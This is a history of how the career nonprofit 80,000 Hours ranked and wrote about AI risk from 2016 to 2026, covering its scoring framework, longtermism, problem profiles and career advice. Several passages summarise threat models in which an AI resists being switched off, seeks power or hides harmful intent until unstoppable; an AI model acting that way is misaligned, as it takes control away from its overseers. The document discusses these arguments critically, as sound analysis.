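# The 80,000 Hours website and its AI content, 2016 to 2026

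## How the site came to rank AI risk first, 2011 to 2017

80,000 Hours is a London-based nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and publishes its advice for free. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Benjamin Todd founded it in Oxford in 2011, when they were deciding what to do with their own careers. The advice they found mostly covered how to apply for a job. Todd recalled in *80,000 Hours, Find a fulfilling career that does good* (2016) that when it discussed doing good, it covered teaching, social work and corporate social responsibility. They raised money and hired a team in July 2012.

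MacAskill also co-founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. In its early years, 80,000 Hours was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main charities. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported spending £23,100 in 2012 and about £250,000 in 2016. Its largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which had given it more than $20 million by 2025.

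The website's career guide teaches general principles for choosing work. Each problem profile assesses one global problem and how a career could help with it, and each career review does the same for a line of work. A podcast began in 2017, and a job board lists selected vacancies at other organisations. Traffic grew from 4,266 visitors in 2011 to 834,310 in the first eleven months of 2016.

Staff edit these pages in place, so the live site is a poor guide to what readers saw in a given year. *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems*, as reprinted by Small Wars Journal in January 2026, states that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or outperform humans at most tasks) could arrive "as soon as 2030". In a copy of the same passage stored that March, 80,000 Hours had changed this to "within the next decade". The 2016 book has also changed. The introduction to a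 later reissue gives the readership as over ten million, while the organisation's own count at the end of 2016 was 1.6 million visitors. Dated posts, annual reviews, stored copies and other people's reposts are more reliable evidence.

### Four causes, side by side

In April 2015 the site did not yet rank AI first. 80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges* (2015) presented four causes that had "gathered the most support" in its community: ending extreme poverty, ending factory farming, protecting the world from global catastrophes, and research into how to do the most good. AI was listed under global catastrophes, alongside biological and nuclear threats and runaway climate change. Staff wrote that AI "might not be the most immediately pressing issue" but could be especially dangerous, and that only a handful of researchers and a couple of million dollars were going into the issue.

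In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026), Todd describes how he and his colleagues kept moving to larger and more neglected problems. They started with global health, then took up factory farming, then the interests of future generations, and then the risk of catastrophes that would end civilisation. He dates the decision on AI to 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much faster than expected.

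The dates suggest that the March 2016 match between an AI and one of the world's top Go players confirmed a view that staff were already forming. 80,000 Hours says its staff had decided in 2015 that technical AI safety researchers were among the scarcest people in their community, and had published a career review to recruit more of them.

### How the scores work

In 2016 staff wrote nine new problem profiles. They also worked with the Global Priorities Project, a research group, to publish the numerical framework that the site uses to rank problems. They based it on an earlier framework from Open Philanthropy, the site's largest funder.

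80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, starts from the quantity a career-changer cares about, the good that one extra person or dollar would do. Nobody can estimate that directly, so the framework splits it into three ratios:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

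The three ratios are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, so the product is the quantity on the left. Problems differ by factors of thousands on each ratio, so staff score them logarithmically, with every two points representing a factor of ten. Because the scores are logarithmic, readers can add them instead of multiplying the ratios.

Robert Wiblin, the organisation's research director, scored AI this way in 2017:

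| Factor | Estimate for AI | Score | Nearby scores in the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years | 15 of 16 | 14 for a 1% cut in extinction risk, 16 for 10% |
| Neglectedness | About $10 million a year in funding | 8 of 12 | 6 for $100 million, 10 for $1 million |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% | 4 of 8 | 2 for 0.1%, 6 for 10% |

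The total is 27. If the risk is about 3.2%, the logarithmic midpoint of 1% and 10%, doubling the effort removes a hundredth of it, or 0.032 percentage points. The rubric gives the same neglectedness score to $10 million a year and to 100 full-time staff, so one more person supplies about a hundredth of a doubling and cuts the risk by 0.0003 percentage points, or roughly three chances in a million. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours' own conversion table, in which 28 points correspond to 0.001% and 27 to about a third of that.

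Staff told readers not to rely on such absolute figures and to compare the differences between problems' scores instead. Staff were reasonably confident that one problem was the better choice if it scored at least four points higher than another, and saw a difference of three or fewer as a close call.

The scale score depends on two judgements. The first is how bad a "serious catastrophe" would be. Wiblin's estimate is for such a catastrophe, but the rubric gives points for reducing the risk of extinction or improving the expected value of the future. If only one serious catastrophe in ten would be that bad, the score falls from 15 to 13. The second is how to weigh extinction risk against years of healthy life. Cutting extinction risk by 1% earns 14 points, the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, and 80,000 Hours calls trade-offs of this kind "extremely uncertain".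 A reader who gives less weight to people not yet born could accept all of Wiblin's estimates about AI and still rank problems differently.

### The case for AI risk in 2016 and 2017

80,000 Hours published its first AI profile in April 2016. The accompanying announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, argued that many experts saw a significant chance of machines surpassing human abilities this century, that accidents or misuse could be catastrophic, and that funding for work on the problem was "well under $10 million a year". It said the main way to help was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics on keeping an AI's goals in line with human intentions.

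Wiblin's expanded 2017 version, which survives in full as a repost on the site American Security Today, starts from an analogy. Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, so the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. If machines become more intelligent than humans, the fate of humans may depend on what machines do.

Wiblin supported the claim that this could happen soon with AlphaGo's results and a survey of researchers. AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, beat a professional player in October 2015. Five months later it won four games out of five against one of the world's best players, and it then won 60 games in a row against top players. Go has far too many possible moves for brute-force search, and some experts had expected computers to take at least another decade to master it. The survey went to the 100 most-cited living computer science researchers.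 More than half of the 29 who replied saw a better than even chance that machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2050. But the response rate was low, and people who find the question interesting are more likely to answer it. Wiblin conceded that AlphaGo's successes "are just games" and that past technology forecasts had often been badly wrong.

Wiblin next argued that a capable machine could do terrible things while following its instructions. In his example, a drug company hands more and more of its research to algorithms and sets them the goal of reducing cancer. The algorithms produce a drug that works, and everyone takes it. Years later, a hidden molecular clock in the drug releases a toxin that kills them all, which meets the goal because people who die early do not live to develop cancer. He argued that people could not rely on switching such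 a system off, since an intelligent system would behave well until it was certain that nobody could do so. The reasoning assumes that a machine will do "exactly, and literally" what its makers program it to do, an assumption that had to be reworked in later versions of the profile.

Wiblin next argued that AI safety was neglected. He put worldwide spending on it at $9 million for 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, with fewer than 100 people working on it directly. Over 100 times as much was spent on making AI more powerful, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. He reasoned that because the field was so small, the easiest discoveries had yet to be made.

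The people he consulted were well informed and mostly agreed with each other. He named the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors; the researchers Jan Leike and Miles Brundage; Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Daniel Dewey, who worked full-time on finding researchers and funding opportunities in the field. All of them already worked on the problem or funded work on it, while the sceptics were represented only by their writings.

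Wiblin included those sceptics' views. Some thought superhuman machines were a long way off. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people gradually, with progress spread so widely that no single actor would gain outsized influence. Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that engineers could build AI as a passive tool instead of an agent, though by 2017 he had changed his mind and represented one of the field's major funders. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning academic, doubted that anyone could make meaningful predictions so far ahead.

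Wiblin replied to all four that a significant and growing share of relevant experts were worried, and that people buy fire insurance without being certain their house will burn down. That is a decent argument that somebody should work on AI safety. It does not address the substance of Hanson's view, and it cannot by itself justify ranking AI above every other problem, since one could insure against many unlikely disasters. Justifying the ranking also requires the numbers on neglect and solvability.

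He gave a longer answer to people who thought it was too early to start. Surveys suggested perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, the solution might need a series of insights that have to come one after another, and even research that proved useless could leave behind a community ready to act. He did not rebut the worry that the problem might be too hard. He wrote that someone could accept the danger, doubt that research would help, and reasonably choose to work on something else.

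### The solvability estimate

That concession matters because solvability is the least supported of the three scores. Wiblin introduced the 1% with "we think" and didn't show how he derived it. In his summary, he wrote that progress might be fast or slow and that nobody knew which. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future, and that the score for problems needing new techniques usually comes from judgement.

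*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a forum post of 13 February 2017, redefined solvability, until then a qualitative score, as the share of a problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve. One reader objected the same day with the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. If $10 million has already been committed, doubling that amount covers another 1% of the cost; if $100 million has been committed, doubling it covers another 10%. The drug looks ten times more solvable only because more money has already been committed. The total score doesn't change, since neglectedness falls by exactly as much as solvability rises, but the example shows that a solvability score means little unless the budget is also given.

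80,000 Hours estimated that doubling the $10 million a year spent on AI risk would remove about 1% of the risk. This estimate is compatible with very different views of how solvable the problem is. If progress were proportional to money, about $1 billion a year would eliminate the risk. 80,000 Hours thinks logarithmic returns are more likely, with each doubling removing about another 1%. A thousandfold increase, to $10 billion a year, would then remove only about a tenth of the risk. That is hard to reconcile with Wiblin's statement that humanity could probably overcome the technical challenge if it put in the effort. However, the framework counts only deliberate effort as funding and accounts for other people's incidental contributions in the solvability score. A low score may therefore partly reflect an expectation that AI developers would solve much of the problem for their own reasons.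 Wiblin did not say whether he meant this.

An estimate ten times too high lowers AI's score by two points. That is enough to reorder problems with similar totals, but it changes very little when AI is compared with problems far down the list.

### What "first since 2016" rests on

The claim that AI risk ranked clearly first comes from *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, a June 2025 post in which 80,000 Hours staff wrote that they had ranked it as their "top pressing problem" since 2016. On the list page stored in March 2026, they wrote more loosely that AI and catastrophic pandemics had both been "top issues since 2016". Wiblin's 2017 rating was "first tier", which he explained as meaning "among the most pressing problems to work on".

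A tier can include several problems, so the 2017 label does not show whether the site ranked AI first. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, confirms in his blog post *Best problems to work on?* that the site displayed a table of scored problems, which he plotted in three dimensions. He does not say which problem scored highest. His own list of risks to humanity's survival put AI third, behind nuclear war and biotechnology.

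The best evidence for the ranking is a short, undated entry on a reference site, Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, which cites the 2016 list directly. AI was the highest-rated of ten areas, and the scores implied it was over a thousand times more promising than developing-world health, the lowest-rated. That ratio corresponds to a gap of more than six points, so the solvability estimate alone would have to be wrong by a factor of over a thousand to close it. 80,000 Hours did not believe the true differences between problems were as large as its scores implied.

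Second-hand evidence therefore supports the 2025 claim, but it gives less support to the 2026 wording on pandemics. According to the same entry, 80,000 Hours "recommended" only three areas in 2016: AI, promoting effective altruism, and research into which problems to prioritise. Everything else on the list was "sometimes recommended". The other two recommended areas were ways of getting better at solving problems in general, so AI was the only specific danger in the top group.

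The organisation's own work did not yet reflect the ranking. In its December 2016 review, it still described its purpose as helping a generation contribute to "ending global poverty, factory farming, existential risks, and other global challenges". It also tracked plan changes, cases where someone changed career plans because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. Of the 32 plan changes it rated most valuable in 2015 and 2016, 16 involved people going to work for effective altruist organisations and four were in AI safety or machine learning.

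## The longtermist turn and the rewritten case for AI risk, 2017 to 2023

Two years after the December 2016 review, staff at 80,000 Hours described their focus areas in terms of the long-term future and no longer listed global poverty or factory farming. The change was based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority because so many people could live in it.

80,000 Hours' *How important are future generations?* (2013) had already argued that changing civilisation's long-run path matters much more than the realistic near-term effects of what people do. But in 2016, 80,000 Hours treated the long-run future as specialist material, covering it in an "advanced" workshop for people who already knew the career guide.

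Concern for future generations became prominent in 80,000 Hours' content in autumn 2017. In September, the 80,000 Hours Podcast released an interview with Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, with a summary that called the welfare of future generations "our number one moral concern". In October, Todd published a long article making the same case.

### The argument about future generations

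The article has had several titles, which makes it hard to trace. Bibliographies list it as 80,000 Hours' *Why our impact in millions of years could be what most matters* (2017) and as Todd's *Longtermism* (2017). In an early copy, which survives on another site as *The value of the distant future*, Todd called the idea the "long-term value thesis". In a version from about 2020, reposted on empirics.asia, he noted that most people now called it longtermism.

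Todd started from the size of the future. The Earth could stay habitable for 600 to 800 million years, people might settle other planets, and their lives might be much better than lives today. The size of the future is the number of generations multiplied by the number of people in each and by how well they live. In his example, a 10% chance that civilisation lasts another 10 million generations gives an expected one million future generations, which makes the future at least 100,000 times bigger than the present. He thought this mattered to anyone who wants more of something good, such as happiness, justice or art.

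Economists might reply that benefits count for less the later they arrive. Todd accepted this for money, which people can invest, but not for welfare. If welfare were discounted at 3% a year, one person's suffering today would matter as much as that of 16 trillion people in a thousand years.

Todd spent longer on the person-affecting view, which holds that ethics is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. In its simple form, the view implies that nothing is wrong with creating someone whose whole life is agony. Its defenders can answer that creating miserable lives is bad while creating happy ones is neutral. But then it makes no difference whether one creates a person with an amazing life or one with a life barely worth living, which Todd found bizarre. He admitted that rejecting the view also has an odd implication, that a world full of people with barely worthwhile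 lives could be better than a world with fewer, happier people. He therefore gave the view some weight and called the long-term future the "key, but not only, moral concern".

The last step in the argument concerned how to change the future. Todd saw little promise in speeding up progress, because where civilisation ends up matters more than how fast it gets there, and because the world already spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development. He put reducing the risk of extinction first, because extinction would permanently settle where civilisation ends up.

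The worked example depends heavily on its 10% figure. Civilisation only lasts for millions of generations if its risk of extinction falls close to zero and stays there. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, the expected future would be about ten centuries long, and most of the enormous numbers would disappear. Todd mentioned that his example requires a "stable state" of low risk, but he offered the figure as an illustration and didn't defend it.

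AI does not appear in the early copy. Todd's examples of things that could end or derail civilisation were nuclear war, runaway climate change, a totalitarian government that nobody could overthrow, and genetic engineering. The article defended the weight that the site's scoring system had put on extinction risk since 2016. It can't be the origin of the AI ranking, which was already more than a year old. Staff have since rewritten the article, and the current version, *Longtermism*, names advanced AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as the biggest extinction risks.

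### "Key ideas" replaces the career guide

According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), technical AI safety was the organisation's largest focus area that year, and more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming for such research because of its advice. Staff also took some credit for shifting the effective altruism community's focus towards the long-term future and animal welfare, "rather than only global poverty".

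In the next annual review, 80,000 Hours (2019) listed five focus areas: AI, biological risks, research into global priorities, building effective altruism, and better decision-making in institutions.

The career guide, still the main way into the site, did not fit these priorities. It opened with articles on job satisfaction and giving away 10% of one's income. In the notes to that review, 80,000 Hours (2019) said the guide should probably open with choosing a problem, extinction risk or longtermism. Staff also found it too simple for the readers they most wanted to reach, people aged 25 to 35 who could soon contribute to research, management or policy in a field like AI safety. They planned to replace it with a series called "key ideas."

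80,000 Hours has dated the replacement of the guide to both 2018, when staff began the change, and 2019, when readers saw it. According to the reviews, staff drafted about half of the series during 2018 and realised that autumn that a summary would be enough to replace the guide. They published the summary in April 2019.

The forum announcement, *Using your career to help solve the world's most pressing problems* (2019), shows the new order of presentation. Readers first read about the organisation's ethical views, then the neglected problems it thought most pressing, then career paths that address them, and finally the career strategy that applies to any problem.

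Readers gained a more accurate account of what staff believed. The old guide's article on career capital (the skills, contacts and credentials that help someone have an impact later) had become misleading. Some keen readers took it as a reason to go into consulting or software engineering, when staff thought most of them should enter a recommended path directly or go to graduate school. 80,000 Hours admitted that it had left the article uncorrected for a year.

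Readers lost much of the practical help. Some complained that longtermism and AI safety had replaced general career tools. One wrote that the new page mostly gave people information instead of the tools in the old guide, with much less on how to succeed at work, make a plan or get a job. Staff agreed that this was a downside of putting ideas first. They later tried to make up for it with *A new cause general career planning process*, a set of prompts for writing a career plan whatever problem the reader cares about.

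Staff knew in advance that a narrower site could hurt people. In the 2018 notes they discussed reports that recommending very competitive jobs demoralised readers who couldn't get them. They were "fairly confident" that the narrower audience would still produce more impact, and suggested that other groups could serve everyone else. This was a defensible choice for an organisation with two full-time staff working on content, but it affected the whole effective altruism movement, because 80,000 Hours had by its own account become one of the most common ways for people to discover the movement.

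Many of the site's closest readers concluded that 80,000 Hours now cared about little besides AI. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a staff member, informally polled several highly engaged members of the community and compared their answers with his colleagues' views. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, they thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist work, two to five times more highly than staff did. Staff listed this as a mistake in their communication between about 2017 and 2019. The readers' overestimate was understandable, since AI safety had been the largest focus area in 2017.

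### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments

As part of the remedy, 80,000 Hours aired doubts about AI risk on its own podcast. The guest in 2020 was Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute whose interest in the subject came partly from 80,000 Hours. The organisation's 2016 review counts him among its plan changes. A staff member met him at a Yale event, where they discussed quantum cryptography over dinner, and later told him online that AI risk should be taken seriously and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to 80,000 Hours, he read it.

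Garfinkel complained that people had changed careers because of the arguments in books like that one, while very few had checked the arguments carefully. He questioned three steps in those arguments.

In the classic story of AI risk, one system suddenly goes from unremarkable to far beyond human ability before anyone can react. If progress is gradual, people will see smaller failures first and have a chance to learn from them.

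He also doubted that a system's capabilities can be separated from its goals as easily as the arguments assume. In those arguments, engineers build a highly intelligent system first and work out what it should want afterwards. In machine learning, training shapes both at once, and a system isn't much use as a product if its developer can't get it to do what people want.

The remaining step in the argument is from claims about possible minds to claims about actual ones. Engineers do not pick designs at random, so even if most of the goals a very capable system could have would lead it to harm people, that is little evidence about which goals it will have.

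None of this shows that AI is safe, and Garfinkel did not think it did. He still wanted the field to grow. So few people worked on the problem that a modest chance of disaster was enough to justify adding more. But the site's claim that AI outranked every other problem is much harder to justify from a modest chance.

80,000 Hours also published broader lists of problems and careers for readers to consider. By July 2022 it thought it had overcorrected and that its recent content had probably understated how highly staff ranked AI.

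### Hilton's 2022 profile

A month later the site published its longest problem profile so far, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. Its author, Benjamin Hilton, wrote on the movement's forum that it mainly represented his own views, though the website director and the chief executive broadly agreed with its conclusions. He wrote the profile for people who had spent some time on the site but were unfamiliar with effective altruism.

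The core of the profile is an argument about power-seeking AI, which draws on work by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith:

1. Within decades, developers will probably build systems that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to foresee obstacles.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system's goals match what people intend.
3. A system with other goals has a reason to gain money, influence or computing power, and to avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.
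4. People may deploy such systems anyway, because they look safe or because competitors are about to deploy theirs.
5. If the systems gain enough power, humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

This removes the weakest assumption in Wiblin's 2017 version, that the danger would come from a machine doing exactly what its makers told it to do. Hilton's argument works even if training gives the system goals that nobody wrote down, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. It still assumes that most goals give a system reasons to seek power, so Garfinkel's third doubt applies to it: the risk depends on which goals training actually produces.

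Hilton also described dangers that do not depend on power-seeking, such as AI making conflict between countries worse.

He set out what he considered the best reasons to think he was wrong. There might be plenty of time left, or progress might be gradual. Developers might have to solve the problem anyway to make AI useful, so extra volunteers would add little. The problem might also be so hard that extra effort would achieve nothing. He was less persuaded by the argument that people could simply unplug a dangerous system, since a system good at planning would expect that and act to prevent it.

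| | Wiblin, 2017 | Hilton, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk within 100 years | 1 to 10%, of a "serious catastrophe" | About 10%, of an existential catastrophe |
| Yearly spending on the problem | $9 million (2017) | About $50 million (2020) |
| People working on it directly | Fewer than 100 | About 300 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort cuts the risk by about 1% | "Moderately tractable", with no figure |
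| Main threat | A machine follows its instructions literally, with disastrous results | A system with goals of its own takes power from people |

The risk estimate rose more than it appears to have. Wiblin's range covered any serious catastrophe, while Hilton used the top of that range for a narrower outcome, extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control. Hilton based his figure on other people's estimates and was open to figures as low as 0.5% or well above 50%. That hundredfold spread equals four points on the 2017 scoring scale, a larger gap than staff treated as a close call.

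Under the old scoring system, one more person working on AI risk did about as much good in 2022 as in 2017, even though AI looked more dangerous. A 10% risk raises the scale score from 15 to 16, but a fivefold increase in spending lowers the neglectedness score by about 1.4. If solvability stays the same, the total falls from 27 to 26.6.

The most pointed question on the forum came from a reader who asked how only 300 people could be working on a problem that had topped the movement's agenda for most of a decade. Another reader, who had met many people in the movement focused on AI, also found the number surprisingly low.

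Hilton replied that he had counted strictly. He left out people still training for the work, people working on AI ethics more broadly, and people like himself who wrote about the problem. The field had barely existed ten years earlier, so it had few senior people to train newcomers. He also put the number of engaged effective altruists at up to 10,000, with perhaps one or two thousand of them focused on the long term or on existential risk, and thought it impressive that 10% of that group worked on AI full-time. (By his own numbers it would be 15 to 30%, if all 300 belonged to the movement.)

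These explanations are fair, but the estimate is uncertain. The profile's 90% confidence interval runs from about 100 to about 1,500 people, so the field could have grown anywhere from hardly at all to more than fifteenfold since 2017.

### The career guide returns

By 2022 longtermism was part of the site's basic teaching. The *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022) put a chapter on "the moral significance of future generations" before any discussion of which problem to work on. In 2023, though, staff brought back the career guide they had set aside four years earlier.

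80,000 Hours had expected the key ideas series to reduce the time people spent on the site, but accepted this because it thought the series would attract readers who were more likely to change careers. When it announced the new guide, it acknowledged that the drop was larger than expected. Survey data also suggested that people who did change careers were more likely to have used the old, informal guide, so the theory behind the switch to the series seemed to be wrong.

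Timing may explain some of the survey result. 80,000 Hours had found that people took about two years on average from first using the site to reporting a major plan change, so many of those who had changed careers would have started reading when the old guide was still the main content. The engagement figures are better evidence. Total weekly time on the site rose by about 30% after a quiet launch in May 2023. The key ideas articles stayed online as an "advanced series".

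For the new edition, staff also had to deal with the site's past promotion of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The site had held him up as a model of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors then indicted him. Staff removed most references to him, but kept his "reader story" and podcast interview online with notes about what had happened. 80,000 Hours included featuring him in its list of mistakes, said that staff "deeply regret" it, and reported stricter vetting for such stories.

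In the guide, staff put more emphasis on avoiding harm and discussed Bankman-Fried openly in the part on earning to give. They added "character" to the components of career capital. They also stopped telling readers that it was a mistake to neglect transferable skills, and instead advised "getting good at something that's useful". The forum launch post, *Announcing the new 80,000 Hours career guide*, told readers to aim for steady progress and not to compare their impact with other people's, which addresses the old worry about demoralising them.

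None of the guide's twelve parts was devoted to AI. It came under existential risk, which the guide covered alongside global health, animal welfare and "meta" work such as building the movement. 80,000 Hours was more open than in the first edition about its own focus on existential risk, and gave the effect on future generations as the main reason. But the guide opened with what makes for a dream job. AI also came up in a new section on which skills machines were likely to take over.

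## What the site advised people to do about AI, 2015 to 2024

80,000 Hours advised people on how to get into AI safety before it ranked the problem first. *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) summarised the organisation's first career review of the field. The review was for people who already wanted to do the work, and staff left it to Bostrom and others to address whether the problem mattered. Staff asked academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute what the field needed. They learned that some organisations found it harder to identify researchers they wanted to hire than to raise money.

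### Research careers

The 2015 review included strategy and forecasting in the field, so economists, philosophers and historians could also contribute. People who wanted to do technical work needed to be able to do well in a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. A PhD was the natural next step, though some people could skip it. Staff warned that the work was a professional risk because other academics did not yet respect the subject much, but thought that people who left could find jobs in the technology industry.

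Six years later the field had well-known employers such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and advice on strategy had moved to a separate review of policy careers. In *AI Safety researcher career review*, Todd (2021) told would-be researchers that the first step was usually a PhD in machine learning. He suggested they test their fit by asking whether they could get into a top-five graduate school, which was a much higher bar than in 2015, though not a requirement. He also described a route for engineers, who build the systems that researchers need and could train in industry instead. One of his examples, Daniel Ziegler, dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job.

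In the next version, *AI safety technical research* (June 2023), 80,000 Hours relaxed its advice on the engineering route further. It said strong software engineers could apply for jobs straight away without a background in machine learning. It still treated a top-ten PhD programme as the benchmark for people who wanted to lead research, and described mathematics as a way into theoretical work.

Shorter routes make sense if powerful AI may arrive soon. In August 2023 a reader, Tyler Johnston, commented under Todd's post that the advice about PhDs might be out of date. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that people considering a PhD might not have time for one and should just work on the problem.

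### Policy careers

Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the site's first guide to AI policy in 2017. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him about it for the podcast's first episode, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*.

In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems. The rest dealt with issues like driverless cars and drones. He listed four kinds of role: research, jobs in government or industry, advocacy, and recruiting other people. He recommended research to people with research experience, because there were few good proposals to advocate, and he expected that implementing long-term policies would not become especially critical for years.

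To get into the field, he advised readers to learn one relevant discipline deeply, such as law, economics, political science or security studies, read about three AI papers a week, and get some experience in or around government. They should also be ready to move when power changed hands. He warned that clumsy work could do harm, for example by persuading governments that AI would give them an edge over rivals and so encouraging an arms race. Staff have since marked the guide as probably outdated and added newer material to it.

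Later articles promoted policy work more strongly. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* rated policy work as important as technical work and more neglected, at a time when perhaps 20 to 50 researchers worked full-time on technical safety. *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, based on conversations with senior officials, federal employees and congressional staffers, argued that a significant number of people should specialise in US AI policy.

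In June 2023 the site published a new review of AI governance. According to *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, the release of ChatGPT had by then increased interest in regulating AI and might have created openings for policy. The wait Brundage had predicted seemed to be ending after about six years.

### From articles to one-on-one advice

The articles also helped staff find people to advise in person. The 2015 summary invited readers who wanted to enter the field to fill out a form. By the end of 2016, the review had more than 8,000 views, and 80,000 Hours had identified 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject, were concerned about existential risks, wanted to enter AI safety research, and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. Staff found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. One person had taken a job at a leading AI company and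 another at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People could meet all these criteria without having done any safety research, so the 46 are best understood as people preparing to enter the field.

In 2017 staff drew up their first explicit list of priority paths, the types of career they thought were especially high-impact. They based it on a survey of community leaders and their own view of what each problem area lacked. The paths they added included AI policy, AI strategy and expertise on China. They published articles and podcasts about these paths, invited readers to apply for coaching, and stopped giving workshops to concentrate on individuals.

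80,000 Hours published figures for September 2017, a typical month. About 3,000 people spent at least five minutes on a problem profile or career review, 225 applied for coaching, and 41 received it. Those 41 wrote out their plans, had a call of 30 to 60 minutes, and often received introductions to specialists or employers. Staff expected the month's work to produce about eight top-rated plan changes within 18 months, at around $8,100 each.

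Staff rated each plan change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to its size and expected impact. Pledging 10% of one's income to charity was typically a 1, while a 10 usually meant the person had entered a priority path. The number of 10s rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017, when technical AI safety was the largest focus. More than half of the technical safety cases were similar. The person was in their early to mid twenties, had a quantitative degree, and had heard of effective altruism but wasn't active in it. They found the site's advice more concrete than anything else available and applied for coaching.

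It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Frances Ding, a Harvard student, had planned to go to medical school but switched to AI safety after reading the site and attending a workshop. She had first heard about the ideas through Harvard's effective altruism group, though, and her professors had reassured her that the path was practical. 80,000 Hours thought it unlikely that she would have chosen AI safety without its help, but possible that she would have changed careers anyway.

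Staff also showed how much their estimate depended on the number of years they assumed each career change had redirected. By late 2017 they had recorded 100 top-rated changes. These added up to 3,000 years if each redirected 30 years of someone's career, but to 200 if 80,000 Hours only made each change happen two years sooner. 80,000 Hours considered the two-year figure conservative, but it had no comparison group to test it against, and most of the people it coached already had some involvement in effective altruism.

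The totals also depended on a few individual judgements. In 2017 staff added ratings of 100 and 1,000 for exceptional cases. They gave one person a 1,000, roughly two fifths of that year's weighted total of about 2,400.

Staff judged that 40% of the people behind the top-rated changes in 2017 had started having an impact, down from 72% the year before, because more of them were heading for graduate school. Of the 15 or more people studying to go into AI safety research, one had published a paper on the subject and three were working on one.

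### The job board

80,000 Hours launched its job board in 2017 with about ten vacancies. The board drew over 70,000 views that year, but staff knew of no clear case of anyone switching jobs because of it and did not plan to invest more. It grew enormously all the same, as figures from 80,000 Hours (2025) show:

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
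| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

These figures cover every problem on the site, not just AI. Staff know of 142 people who landed an opportunity in 2024 that they had found on the board, including volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. Even at that upper figure, there would be only about one placement for every 2,300 clicks. A click takes little effort, so the low rate doesn't show that the board is failing, but it does make clicks a poor measure of careers changed. Some of the people placed might also have found their opportunities without the board.

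Personal advice also grew, from 284 calls in 2020 to 1,317 in 2024, but applications grew faster, from 909 to 9,444. Most people who clicked on a vacancy can't have discussed it with an adviser. This mattered most for jobs at the companies building advanced AI, where the site advised readers to think very carefully before applying.

### Jobs at AI companies

In 2021 the only OpenAI roles Todd was confident about recommending were in policy, safety and security, and he was similarly cautious about DeepMind. Two years later the site was more open to other roles. In *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (2023), Hilton's verdict was "it's complicated". He thought the biggest effect of such a job for people early in their careers was probably the career capital. He guessed that speeding up AI's capabilities was harmful overall, but that many of the roles doing so, especially junior ones, would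 not be harmful. He described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, as "reasonably inclined towards safety". The article, later retitled *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, still had that wording in a copy stored in May 2024.

The job board reflected this view. In May 2023 a forum user called Remmelt complained privately to staff about listings at OpenAI and Anthropic, including IT support and product work, and in February 2024 he complained publicly. Staff removed one listing after each complaint. Hilton defended the rest, saying that working at these companies, even outside safety, could be "the best career step for some of our readers".

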